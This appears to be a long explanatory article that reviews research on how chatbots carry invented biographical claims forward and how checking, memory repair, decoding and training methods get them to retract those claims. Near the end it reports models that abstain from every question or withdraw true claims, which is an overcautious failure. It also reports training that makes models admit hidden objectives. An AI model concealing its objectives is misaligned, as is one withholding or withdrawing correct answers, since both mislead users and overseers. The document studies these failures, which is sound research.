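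Open questions, such as "Where did she study?", also worked better than yes-or-no questions, such as "Did she study at Bristol?" On a harder list task with the draft hidden, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

### How much does a fresh session help?

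More recent evidence for fresh sessions is weaker than one might expect. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in a total of 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude then reviewed each piece, either in the session that produced it or in a new one. The scores below combine the share of planted errors that the review found with the share of its objections that matched a planted error.

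| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The new session clearly did better than a second review in the same session, though the second review also differed from the others in language, which may explain part of its poor result. The new session's lead over a single same-session review was small enough to be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that this lead was significant, but it was no longer significant after Song excluded a run whose records might not have been genuine model output.

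The best method found only 27% of the planted errors, though it found 48% of the factual ones. Asking a chatbot to review its answer a second time in the same conversation may therefore be worse than not asking. However, the study contains no biographies, and planted errors can be easier for a model to recognize than its own.

Checks also produce false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that compares a model's claims with official guidelines and has the model correct any that seem to conflict. The model initially produced 284 hallucinations, and after correction 32 final answers (1.7%) were wrong. But only 45–51% of the conflicts the system flagged were real. Many of the false alarms were probably about wording, such as a slightly altered threshold.

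A biography checker this unreliable would often challenge true details. That might be acceptable when the detail is an accusation of embezzlement, but it would be annoying if the chatbot retracted a correct statement about somebody's degree. There is also no official account of Tarrowby's life to check claims against.

### Changing what the model rereads

A developer can also remove some of the model's earlier answers from its input as the conversation continues. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots about subjects such as coding, science and creative writing. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer each later question with different parts of the history. GPT-5 then judged which answers were better and which stayed on topic.

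The table applies their versions of the history to the Tarrowby conversation, at the point where the user asks who supervised her thesis.

| What the model rereads | What it would contain about Tarrowby | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Bristol and the doctorate | — |
| One-sentence summaries of its answers, plus the user's messages | Probably both | Often as good or better |
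| The last exchange | The doctorate | Often as good |
| The user's messages only | "What degree did she take there?" | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Only the question about the thesis | Much worse |

Replacing the conversation history with summaries, or keeping only the last exchange, reduced the context about eightfold. Summaries also made the answers about 25% shorter, partly because the models stopped repeating themselves. A language model classified 36.4% of users' later messages as needing no history, which helps explain why removing so much text did little damage.

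Follow-up questions about a person usually require some of the earlier conversation. The system can't interpret "Who supervised the thesis?" without knowing whose thesis it is, and the question still presupposes a thesis even if the earlier answers are removed. Replacing those answers with a summary may keep a false claim while dropping the uncertainty attached to it. If the chatbot wrote "I believe she took a doctorate at Bristol, though I'm not certain", a one-sentence summary might read "Tarrowby has a doctorate from Bristol."

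The judge also assessed whether answers were clear, accurate and responsive, but did not check each claim about a person against evidence, so a fluent but invented answer about Professor Harle could win a comparison. The main results are therefore stronger evidence that developers can shorten conversations with little loss in rated quality than that shortening them would stop models from inventing biographies.

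Huang and colleagues looked for false facts in a smaller analysis of 729 answers by GPT-5.2. Another model classified 14.3% of them as "polluted" by earlier answers, meaning that GPT-5.2 had reused something inappropriate, such as old code or a mistaken assumption. In 27 cases, it repeated a false fact or treated it as true. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with Wikipedia text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again, it no longer did so in any of the 27 cases.

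That result rules out the length of the conversation as the cause, but it is partly true by definition, because a model can't carry over a false fact from an earlier answer that is no longer there. The analysis doesn't show whether the new answers contained different false facts, and a new answer about Tarrowby might well contain some. Li and colleagues' experiment with "Acknowledged" is stronger evidence that removing old answers improves new ones, though it didn't use questions about people.

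### Repairing one part of the conversation

Removing every earlier answer would also remove the true ones, such as the statement that Tarrowby is a judge. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) try to find and repair only the part that caused the problem. Their method, Loci, is for assistants that have misunderstood what a user wants. For example, if a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", it will rule out every suitable flight, however well it handles the rest of the conversation.

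Loci starts when the user rejects a suggestion. It considers every option the user might have wanted and gives each a probability, *b*(*x*), based on how well it fits the conversation. The probability that recorded requirement *i* is wrong is then the total probability of the options it rules out:

$$c_i = \sum_{x\,\text{ruled out by}\,i} b(x)$$

If the flights that "before 6 p.m." rules out have a combined probability of 80%, that requirement is probably the mistake. Loci removes a requirement if it is very likely wrong, asks the user about it if it is fairly likely wrong, and otherwise leaves the record unchanged.

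In guessing games where Llama 3.1 8B had made its own mistakes, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further turns to reach the right answer, compared with 41.8 when starting over. Loci needed 46–79% fewer turns than the best alternative in each of four subject areas. Llama was also worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes, possibly because whatever caused the misunderstanding also affected the diagnosis.

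This success would be hard to repeat with a biography, because Loci needs a list of options that includes the right one and a user who can recognize it. Someone booking a flight knows when they want to leave, but a user who asks where Tarrowby studied could help only by checking another source.

For a biography, the system would have to find the first false claim and everything that depends on it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) uses a similar approach, with a prompt that instructs a model to find the earliest turn with a hallucination, mark the later errors it caused as "propagation", and suggest corrections. In the Tarrowby conversation, this should lead the system to withdraw the year and the supervisor along with the doctorate. But the model may label an error as propagation just because it came later.

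### Errors saved in memory

Some chatbots save information from one conversation for use in others. If one has saved "Tarrowby has a doctorate from Bristol", ten new chats could all repeat the error. Anyone using the ten-session check should switch this feature off first.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how such errors persist. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each, about topics such as a user's profile, plans and preferences. At the third turn, they replaced the model's answer with either a correct version or one containing a single false statement. They then controlled whether the false version reached the model's memory, the simulated user's next question, or both, which separates two effects that ordinary conversations usually combine.

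The false statement soon became rare in normal answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, introducing it in both ways made the next answer 58 percentage points more likely to rely on it, but an answer 12 turns later only 4 points more likely. The statement lasted longer in memory, and direct questions could still elicit it after it had stopped appearing in normal answers. It stayed in memory much longer in a system that stored each exchange as a separate entry than in one that kept rewriting a single record.

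Xiao and colleagues then tried to undo the error's effects a few turns later. Restoring only the conversation reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%. An apology in the chat may therefore do little good if the system keeps the false claim in its memory.

These figures probably overstate how much memory matters in general, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the error was saved to memory. Many errors in real conversations would never be saved. The repair test also used just one small model. The facts concerned the user, but the repair doesn't depend on that, so a saved falsehood about somebody else might persist in the same way.

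### Changing how the system picks words

Developers can also intervene while the model is writing. The simplest setting to change is the temperature, which controls how strongly the system favours the most probable words. A temperature *T* changes each probability *p* to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If the model's original probability for Bristol is 15%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises it to about 37%. As the temperature approaches zero, the chatbot says "Bristol" every time. Lowering the temperature makes the guess more consistent without giving the model any information about Tarrowby, and it also stops the ten-session check from working.

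Raising the temperature doesn't seem to help either. Zhang and colleagues repeated their puzzles at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, and errors and snowballing stayed about as common as at zero. They also argued against restricting the system to the most probable words, since this would make an immediate "yes" or "no" even more likely.

They had more hope for beam search, which develops several possible answers at once and keeps the one that is most probable overall. An answer that began cautiously might end up more probable than one that began with a false "Yes". OpenAI's service didn't allow them to test this. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) later compared beam search with other methods on biographies, though not on the original puzzles. The table gives factual precision for ordinary decoding and three of the methods in that comparison.

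| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 47.1% | 47.0% | 40.7% |
| Beam search | 44.9% | 48.2% | 41.4% |
| DoLa, which compares predictions from different layers | 47.3% | 45.6% | 28.6% |
| DESCAPE, their own method | 67.2% | 47.9% | 40.8% |

DESCAPE relies on a band of layers that seems important for recalling facts. Ryu and colleagues switched these layers off and measured how much the probability of each word dropped. The drop was larger for factual words, such as names and numbers, than for words like "the", and unusually large drops were more common when the word was false. DESCAPE estimates this drop for each possible next word, penalizes words with an unusually large drop, and favours those with a moderate one.

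This added 20 percentage points for Llama but almost nothing for the other two models, so a developer would have to test it on each new model before relying on it. It slowed generation by only about 10%.

Chakrabarti used a stronger model to guide a weaker one. At each step, the method compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next word:

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{weaker}}(x) - \log p_{\text{stronger}}(x)$$

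When the models disagree enough, the method lowers the weaker model's probability for words on which the disagreement is unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. Starting the method after a false claim cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. Applying it only between one false claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second false claims.

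This suggests that the choice of words after a mistake affects whether another follows, but it doesn't establish that the first mistake caused the second. Some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model's knowledge, because the method can suppress words to which that model assigns very low probability. If neither model had information about Tarrowby, both might produce the same plausible supervisor.

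A third approach is to check each sentence before writing the next. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) turns the factual details in each sentence into questions and corrects any details that fail the check. The table gives the factual precision of the resulting biographies.

| Model | No checks | Model checks itself | System checks with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8% | 46.7% | 76.9% |
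| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 47.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8% | 75.2% | 94.5% |

Having the model check its own sentences without a search engine helped, but outside evidence helped far more, which suggests that missing knowledge was a bigger problem than early errors causing later ones. If early errors had caused most of the later ones, checking each sentence before continuing should have helped a lot. On Llama 65B, checking during writing gave a precision of 72.9%, only slightly better than the 71.4% from Chain-of-Verification, which waits for a complete draft. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that errors in single-answer biographies don't build up much.

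Web search also helped in Fan and colleagues' conversations, but it would find much less about Tarrowby than about the people in these biographies, who have Wikipedia pages. In her case, EVER's way of handling missing evidence may be more useful. When it finds no evidence for a sentence, it rewrites the sentence, and if the new version is still unsupported, it adds a "not sure" warning.

### Cost, and what the user is told

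These methods need very different amounts of computation. A biography in Manakul and colleagues' study had about eight sentences, so comparing each with 20 new passages took about 160 judgements, on top of writing the passages. *Decoding Memories* (2025) identifies this computation as a major obstacle to such methods, but using fewer passages can reduce it a lot. With four new passages instead of 20, SelfCheckGPT's scores correlated almost as closely with human ratings of whole passages (0.76 compared with 0.78). Chain-of-Verification needs at least 23 calls to the model if there are ten checking questions and an explicit comparison for each, while shortening the history reduces computation and saves money.

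They also differ in what happens to a false claim that the user has already read.

| Method | Extra cost | What the user sees | What happens to the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh sessions | Ten more answers | Ten answers that may disagree | It stays in the original conversation |
| Chain-of-Verification | Many extra calls | Usually just the revised answer | The system drops it |
| Shorter history | Often negative | An ordinary answer | The system drops it, but a question may bring it back |
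| Loci | Occasional questions to the user | A question, or nothing | The system may ask about it or silently remove it |
| Memory repair | One edit to the memory | Nothing, unless the system reports it | The system drops it from future use |
| DESCAPE | About 10% more time | An ordinary answer | The model may avoid writing it |
| EVER | Several calls per sentence | Some "not sure" warnings | The system corrects or flags it before the user reads it |

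Most of these methods were designed to improve the next answer, and none of them guarantees that the chatbot will retract an earlier one. Suppose a developer hides the earlier answers from the chatbot, and it then says it has no information about Tarrowby's education. That is an improvement, but a user who read about the doctorate ten minutes earlier may assume that the chatbot has merely forgotten it. The user may also have already put the claim in an email or an article.

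A system could instead check the doctorate in a fresh session and return the result to the original conversation. If the check found no support, the chatbot could write, "I said that Tarrowby has a doctorate, but I have no reliable information about her education. Please disregard the degree, the year and the supervisor." It could also remove those claims from its memory and keep the retraction in the transcript, so that later answers would take it into account. The parts of this system already exist, but these studies didn't test whether it would reliably retract an invented biography or whether users would notice the retraction.

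## Can a model be trained to retract?

A separate checking system has to run every time somebody asks a question, but developers could instead train the model to withdraw false claims itself. They could use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant example. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trained Gemma 3 12B to deal with false claims in its own long factual answers. About a quarter of their test requests (250 of 999) were biographical.

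### Rewards read from the model's activations

The system uses probes that read Gemma's activations, and it works in four steps:

1. One probe finds each factual claim in the answer, such as a name or a date.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. If this is at least 70%, the system flags the claim.
3. In a separate context, Gemma chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
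4. During training, a further probe scores the passage. There is one for retractions and another for corrections.

To train the probes, Prasad and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check about five million claims from Gemma's answers against the web. Gemini marked 23% as unsupported. The researchers estimate that using Gemini to score every attempt in the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800.

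In the third step, Gemma's prompt attributes the answer to a "student". Models tend to defend their own words more than other people's, so this wording may make retractions easier. Prasad and colleagues don't seem to have compared it with a prompt that names Gemma as the author.

Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. About 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing, but only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. Training gave up to 0.95 points for a good correction, about 0.6 for a good retraction and none for maintaining a claim. Good corrections earned more so that Gemma wouldn't learn to retract everything.

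After training, Gemma's answers contained 58% fewer false claims with the whole system running and the probes choosing the best of 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. The table breaks down this reduction, using averages calculated from the published results.

| Version | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | — |
| Trained Gemma, with nothing added to its answers | 15.8 | 10 points |
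| Trained Gemma, with its corrections and retractions added as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same answers, counting the claims that Gemma successfully corrected or retracted as resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last row also counts as new errors the true claims that Gemma wrongly challenged. The monitoring probes caught 56% of the false claims in these answers, and Gemma handled 58% of those properly. Without the monitoring system, the trained model would give only the first 10 points.

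### Where the 35 points come from

The 35 points are the most relevant part for error propagation because they come from Gemma writing fewer false claims once its corrections were in the text it was continuing, not from counting corrected claims as fixed. We would expect this if early errors caused later ones. A model that invents a doctorate for Ilse Tarrowby and retracts it in the next sentence should be less likely to go on to name a supervisor.

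However, the drop in false claims may have other causes. Gemma made fewer claims overall when the corrections were in the text (59 per answer, down from 63). At its previous error rate, that reduction would account for about one of the six false claims that disappeared.

More importantly, the corrections may have made Gemma more cautious in general. They typically begin with a phrase like "actually, let me check that", and the retractions often advise the reader to double-check. A model that continues from such text may also become more careful about claims unrelated to the one it withdrew.

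The untrained model's results support this. It corrected or retracted only 21% of the false claims the probes caught, yet adding its attempts to the text reduced false claims by 26%, from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer. After training, the success rate was 58% and the reduction was 39%. If the benefit came entirely from preventing errors that depended on earlier ones, nearly tripling the success rate should probably have made a bigger difference. A preliminary analysis of Gemma's activations also found that one correction resembled the next, which Prasad and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model is partly "primed" to be precise.

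Zhao and colleagues found little sign that early errors caused later ones in GPT-4o's biographies, so caution is probably a large part of the effect. Researchers could test this by replacing each false claim with a true one without marking the correction. In another version, they could leave the false claims in place and add retractions of unrelated claims. Error propagation would be the likelier explanation if the unmarked replacements worked better, and caution would be if the unrelated retractions did.

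### Learning from corrected mistakes

A simpler approach is to train the model on examples of a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui found that 5,306 such examples reduced models' blind spot for errors in their own text by 76%. But that test uses inserted errors, so the benefit may not extend to errors a model makes by itself.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which this approach failed. The researchers inserted errors into worked solutions to problems such as long multiplication, followed each error with an admission like "I made a mistake", and then gave the correct step. They trained the model on the admissions and corrections but not on the errors, so that it wouldn't learn to make them. The model still didn't learn to correct itself, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the inserted errors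 and the ones it was prone to make.

Models can also learn the form of a correction without getting better at correcting. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that begin off topic, admit it with a phrase like "Wait, that's not right", and then address the question. The more of these examples the training included, the more often Llama tried to correct itself, but its success rate didn't rise. (The researchers were steering the model off topic throughout the test, which may have limited how good a second attempt could be.)

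Prasad and colleagues tried imitation on factual claims, training a model on the corrections and retractions they had collected for the reward probes. With the monitoring system running, false claims fell by 39%, compared with 31% for the untrained model and 58% after reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model retracted about three times as many claims as it corrected. They ran this comparison only once, but it suggests that imitation helps somewhat and that practice on the model's own errors helps more.

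Yang and Jia, whose fine-tuning raised retraction rates a lot, also used the models' own answers, but only for questions where the model had contradicted its wrong answer in another session.

### Rewarding a better second answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve maths problems, then told it there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Without further training, the model became less accurate because it changed many right answers to wrong ones. Training it on pairs of wrong and right solutions helped slightly. When the researchers added examples in which a right answer stays right, the model no longer corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones.

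Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. A model can earn a high reward by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it, so it never needs to learn to correct anything. Their method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. First, it trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model has mistakes to practise on. Then it trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

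$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ is 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *r*₂ is the same for the second answer, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus is α if the model corrects a wrong answer, −α if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong.

| Version | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
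|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained on wrong and right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all the problems. Before SCoRe training, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the first and second answers. After training, it rose by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe therefore mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone, which wouldn't help much with an invented doctorate that the model needs to retract.

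Later methods include S²R, which trains checking and correcting separately, according to Petrova and Vejsiu. A more recent method deals with disagreement. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with SCoRe and found that it abandoned correct answers when challenged about as often as the original model did.

In Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, the model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate context without being told whether the answer was right. It then judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. The reward covers the first answer, the judgment and the final answer, and it penalizes abandoning a right answer as much as rejecting a correct challenge. Abbasloo and Cheng then tested the model mostly against arguments from other models. The table shows how often its final answer was right when only one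 side was right.

| Situation | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after | Gemma 2 9B, before | Gemma 2 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model was right and the challenger wrong | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| The model was wrong and the challenger right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

The trained models resisted wrong challenges much better but also rejected many more correct ones. If these rates held for any mix of challenges, training would improve Qwen's overall performance only if fewer than about 54% of the challenges were correct, and Gemma's only if fewer than about 63% were.

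Somebody who tells a chatbot that Tarrowby went to Leeds is much more likely to be right than a chatbot that guessed Bristol, so this kind of training could make an invented biography harder to correct. The training also used only questions that the original model sometimes answered correctly. A model might not learn from them how to respond to a correction about somebody it has no information about.

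### Confessions

Training can discourage a model from admitting a fault if the admission lowers the score for its answer. In 2025 OpenAI tried to avoid this by having the model write a separate "confession" after its answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. It reports that the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour.

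The same paper describes a related method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Split personality training goes further in separating honest reporting from answering. It trains the honest reporting into extra weights that are inactive while the model writes its main answer, so this training can't make those answers worse.

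An invented biography is a harder test for confessions than most misbehaviour. If a model ignores an instruction, the transcript contains the instruction and the answer that breaks it. A guess like "Bristol" leaves no such evidence, so the model would need some internal sign that it was guessing. The confession also has to appear in the conversation. If a developer stores it in a log and leaves "Bristol" uncorrected, the user will still believe the claim and the model may build on it in its next answer.

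Still, there is good reason to reward admissions directly. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small Qwen model that had already learned to report failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles. They trained it in 20 separate runs of the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

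Even the later part of training could change this behaviour. Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same saved midpoint, changing only the random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the share of failures that the models admitted ranged from 11% to 88%. A developer who finds that one version of a chatbot admits its mistakes therefore can't assume that the next version will, even if it is just as accurate.

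A control experiment suggests that admissions varied between runs because the training examples gave no clear cue for when to make them. A stock phrase also varied widely between runs when the examples gave no rule for using it, but it was almost perfectly consistent when the examples tied it to a clear cue. Feng and colleagues also made admissions more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers, though this reduced the number of puzzles the smaller models solved.

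Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before an admission made admissions more frequent, much as the word "Wait" can trigger a correction. Adding a message that a checker had rejected the solution did not make admissions more consistent, which suggests that a model may fail to admit an error even when given evidence of it.

### Training to abstain

A model that never invents the doctorate won't have to retract it. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, tested this on biographies of up to four sentences, many of them about obscure people. Their score for an answer with *T* true claims and *F* false ones is

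$$U = T - \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}F$$

where ρ is the target accuracy. An answer whose accuracy is exactly ρ scores zero, the same as declining to answer. The penalty has the same form as the one Kalai and colleagues later proposed for tests. With a target of 50%, each false claim cancels out one true claim.

The model created its own training data. It wrote 16 biographies of a person, rated each claim by how well the biographies agreed on it, and used the most consistent claims to write better versions. After three rounds, it ranked all the versions and a refusal by estimated score. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with claim counts calculated from the published averages.

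| Version | Declined to answer | True claims per request | False claims per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Told to abstain if unsure | 11% | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Trained to imitate its best answers | 73% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 50% | 6.8 | 0.6 |

Reinforcement learning eliminated more than 90% of the false claims without reducing the number of true ones, because the model declined half the requests and wrote much more accurate biographies for the rest. The trained models also usually declined to write about people who didn't exist.

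These are some of the best results on biographies, but the model is old and the test had no follow-up questions. Training also made the claims less specific, since vague claims are more likely to be true. A user who followed up would be asking for the details the model had learned to leave out, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would then decline or guess.

A stricter reward gives one point only if the entire answer is correct. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train Qwen3 models, checking their answers against retrieved documents, and reduced hallucination in long answers by 39.3%. The reward worked substantially better than those that gave partial credit.

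Training to abstain can also go too far. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a full point for success, a fraction *c* for abstaining and nothing for an error. With ordinary reinforcement learning, some models soon abstained from everything. Once a model almost always abstains, it produces hardly any successes to learn from, so there is little to push it back towards answering. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

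$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where *p*ₛ is the probability of success and *p*ₑ the probability of an error. The logarithm makes a small increase in success worth far more when success is rare. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and cost only 3.1 percentage points of success. The model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, which is appropriate if it would otherwise have got most of them wrong.

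Abstaining isn't the same as retracting, however. A model trained this way might decline to name Tarrowby's supervisor without withdrawing the doctorate.

### The cost of false retractions

A model that retracts more false claims will usually retract more true ones as well. Suppose a chatbot makes 90 true claims and 10 false ones, then withdraws 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. This removes 8 false claims and 4.5 true ones. The share of claims that are true rises from 90% to 97.7%, but 36% of the retractions are mistaken. Retracting is still worthwhile unless losing a true claim is more than about 1.8 times as bad as keeping a false one.

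The balance depends heavily on how many of the claims were false. If 90 of the 100 claims were false, retracting at the same rates would remove 72 false claims and an average of only half a true claim. A model should therefore retract claims about somebody like Tarrowby much more readily than claims about Einstein, provided it can tell which kind of person it is writing about.

The next table applies the rates from two of the experiments to 90 true claims and 10 false ones. The tests were very different, so the table isn't a ranking.

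| System | False claims removed | True claims withdrawn or challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 8 | 4.5 |
| Yang and Jia's fine-tuned Llama, on birthplaces | 8.5 | 21 |
| Prasad and colleagues' full system | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Yang and Jia's model looked precise in its own test because half the answers there were wrong. If it behaved the same way on a mostly accurate biography, it would retract more than twice as many true statements as false ones.

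Prasad and colleagues' system does less damage because the monitoring probes rarely flag a true claim. The original Gemma maintained roughly 30–45% of the true claims they did flag, but the trained model maintained almost none, presumably because training had never rewarded it for maintaining a claim.

A false retraction can also lead to more errors in an answer, as a false claim might. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model wrote that it wasn't familiar with any such case, then repeatedly made statements about the case and withdrew them. Prasad and colleagues found that about 3% of answers derailed this way, usually after a mistaken correction near the start that contradicted the premise of the user's question.

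Other retractions were too narrow. The model gave false names and occupations for the parents of the YouTuber PewDiePie, then said it didn't know their names. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction, although the false occupations remained.

### The age of the claim

By the fifth question about Tarrowby, the false claim about her doctorate is several turns old. None of these experiments seems to have tested whether training helps a model retract a claim that old.

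| Training method | When the model reconsidered |
|---|---|
| *Features as Rewards* | Right after the claim, within the same answer |
| Examples of corrected mistakes | Within the same answer, or in a second attempt |
| SCoRe | One turn later |
| Abbasloo and Cheng's method | One turn later, when challenged |
| Confessions | Right after the answer |
| Training to abstain | Before making the claim |

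Kumar and colleagues warn that SCoRe may work less well after the first round of correction, because they trained with only one round. Arora and colleagues trained a model over many turns of Minesweeper, but moves in that game are irreversible, so the model learned when to stop rather than how to retract.

Older claims are harder to retract because other claims may depend on them. Prasad and colleagues prompt Gemma to deal only with the flagged claim, which makes sense when the system flags an invented doctorate before the model has added a year and a supervisor. If the system flags it four questions later, withdrawing only the doctorate would leave the year and the supervisor in place. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that the probes might also be less reliable by then.

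Developers could train a model to retract by letting it answer several follow-up questions and then rewarding it for withdrawing an early false claim and everything that depends on it. They would also have to reward it for keeping true claims, or it might learn to retract everything it has said. Deciding which claims are true could be difficult, because Gemini couldn't find enough information to judge 12% of the claims in Prasad and colleagues' training data, and that share would probably be much higher for people like Tarrowby.
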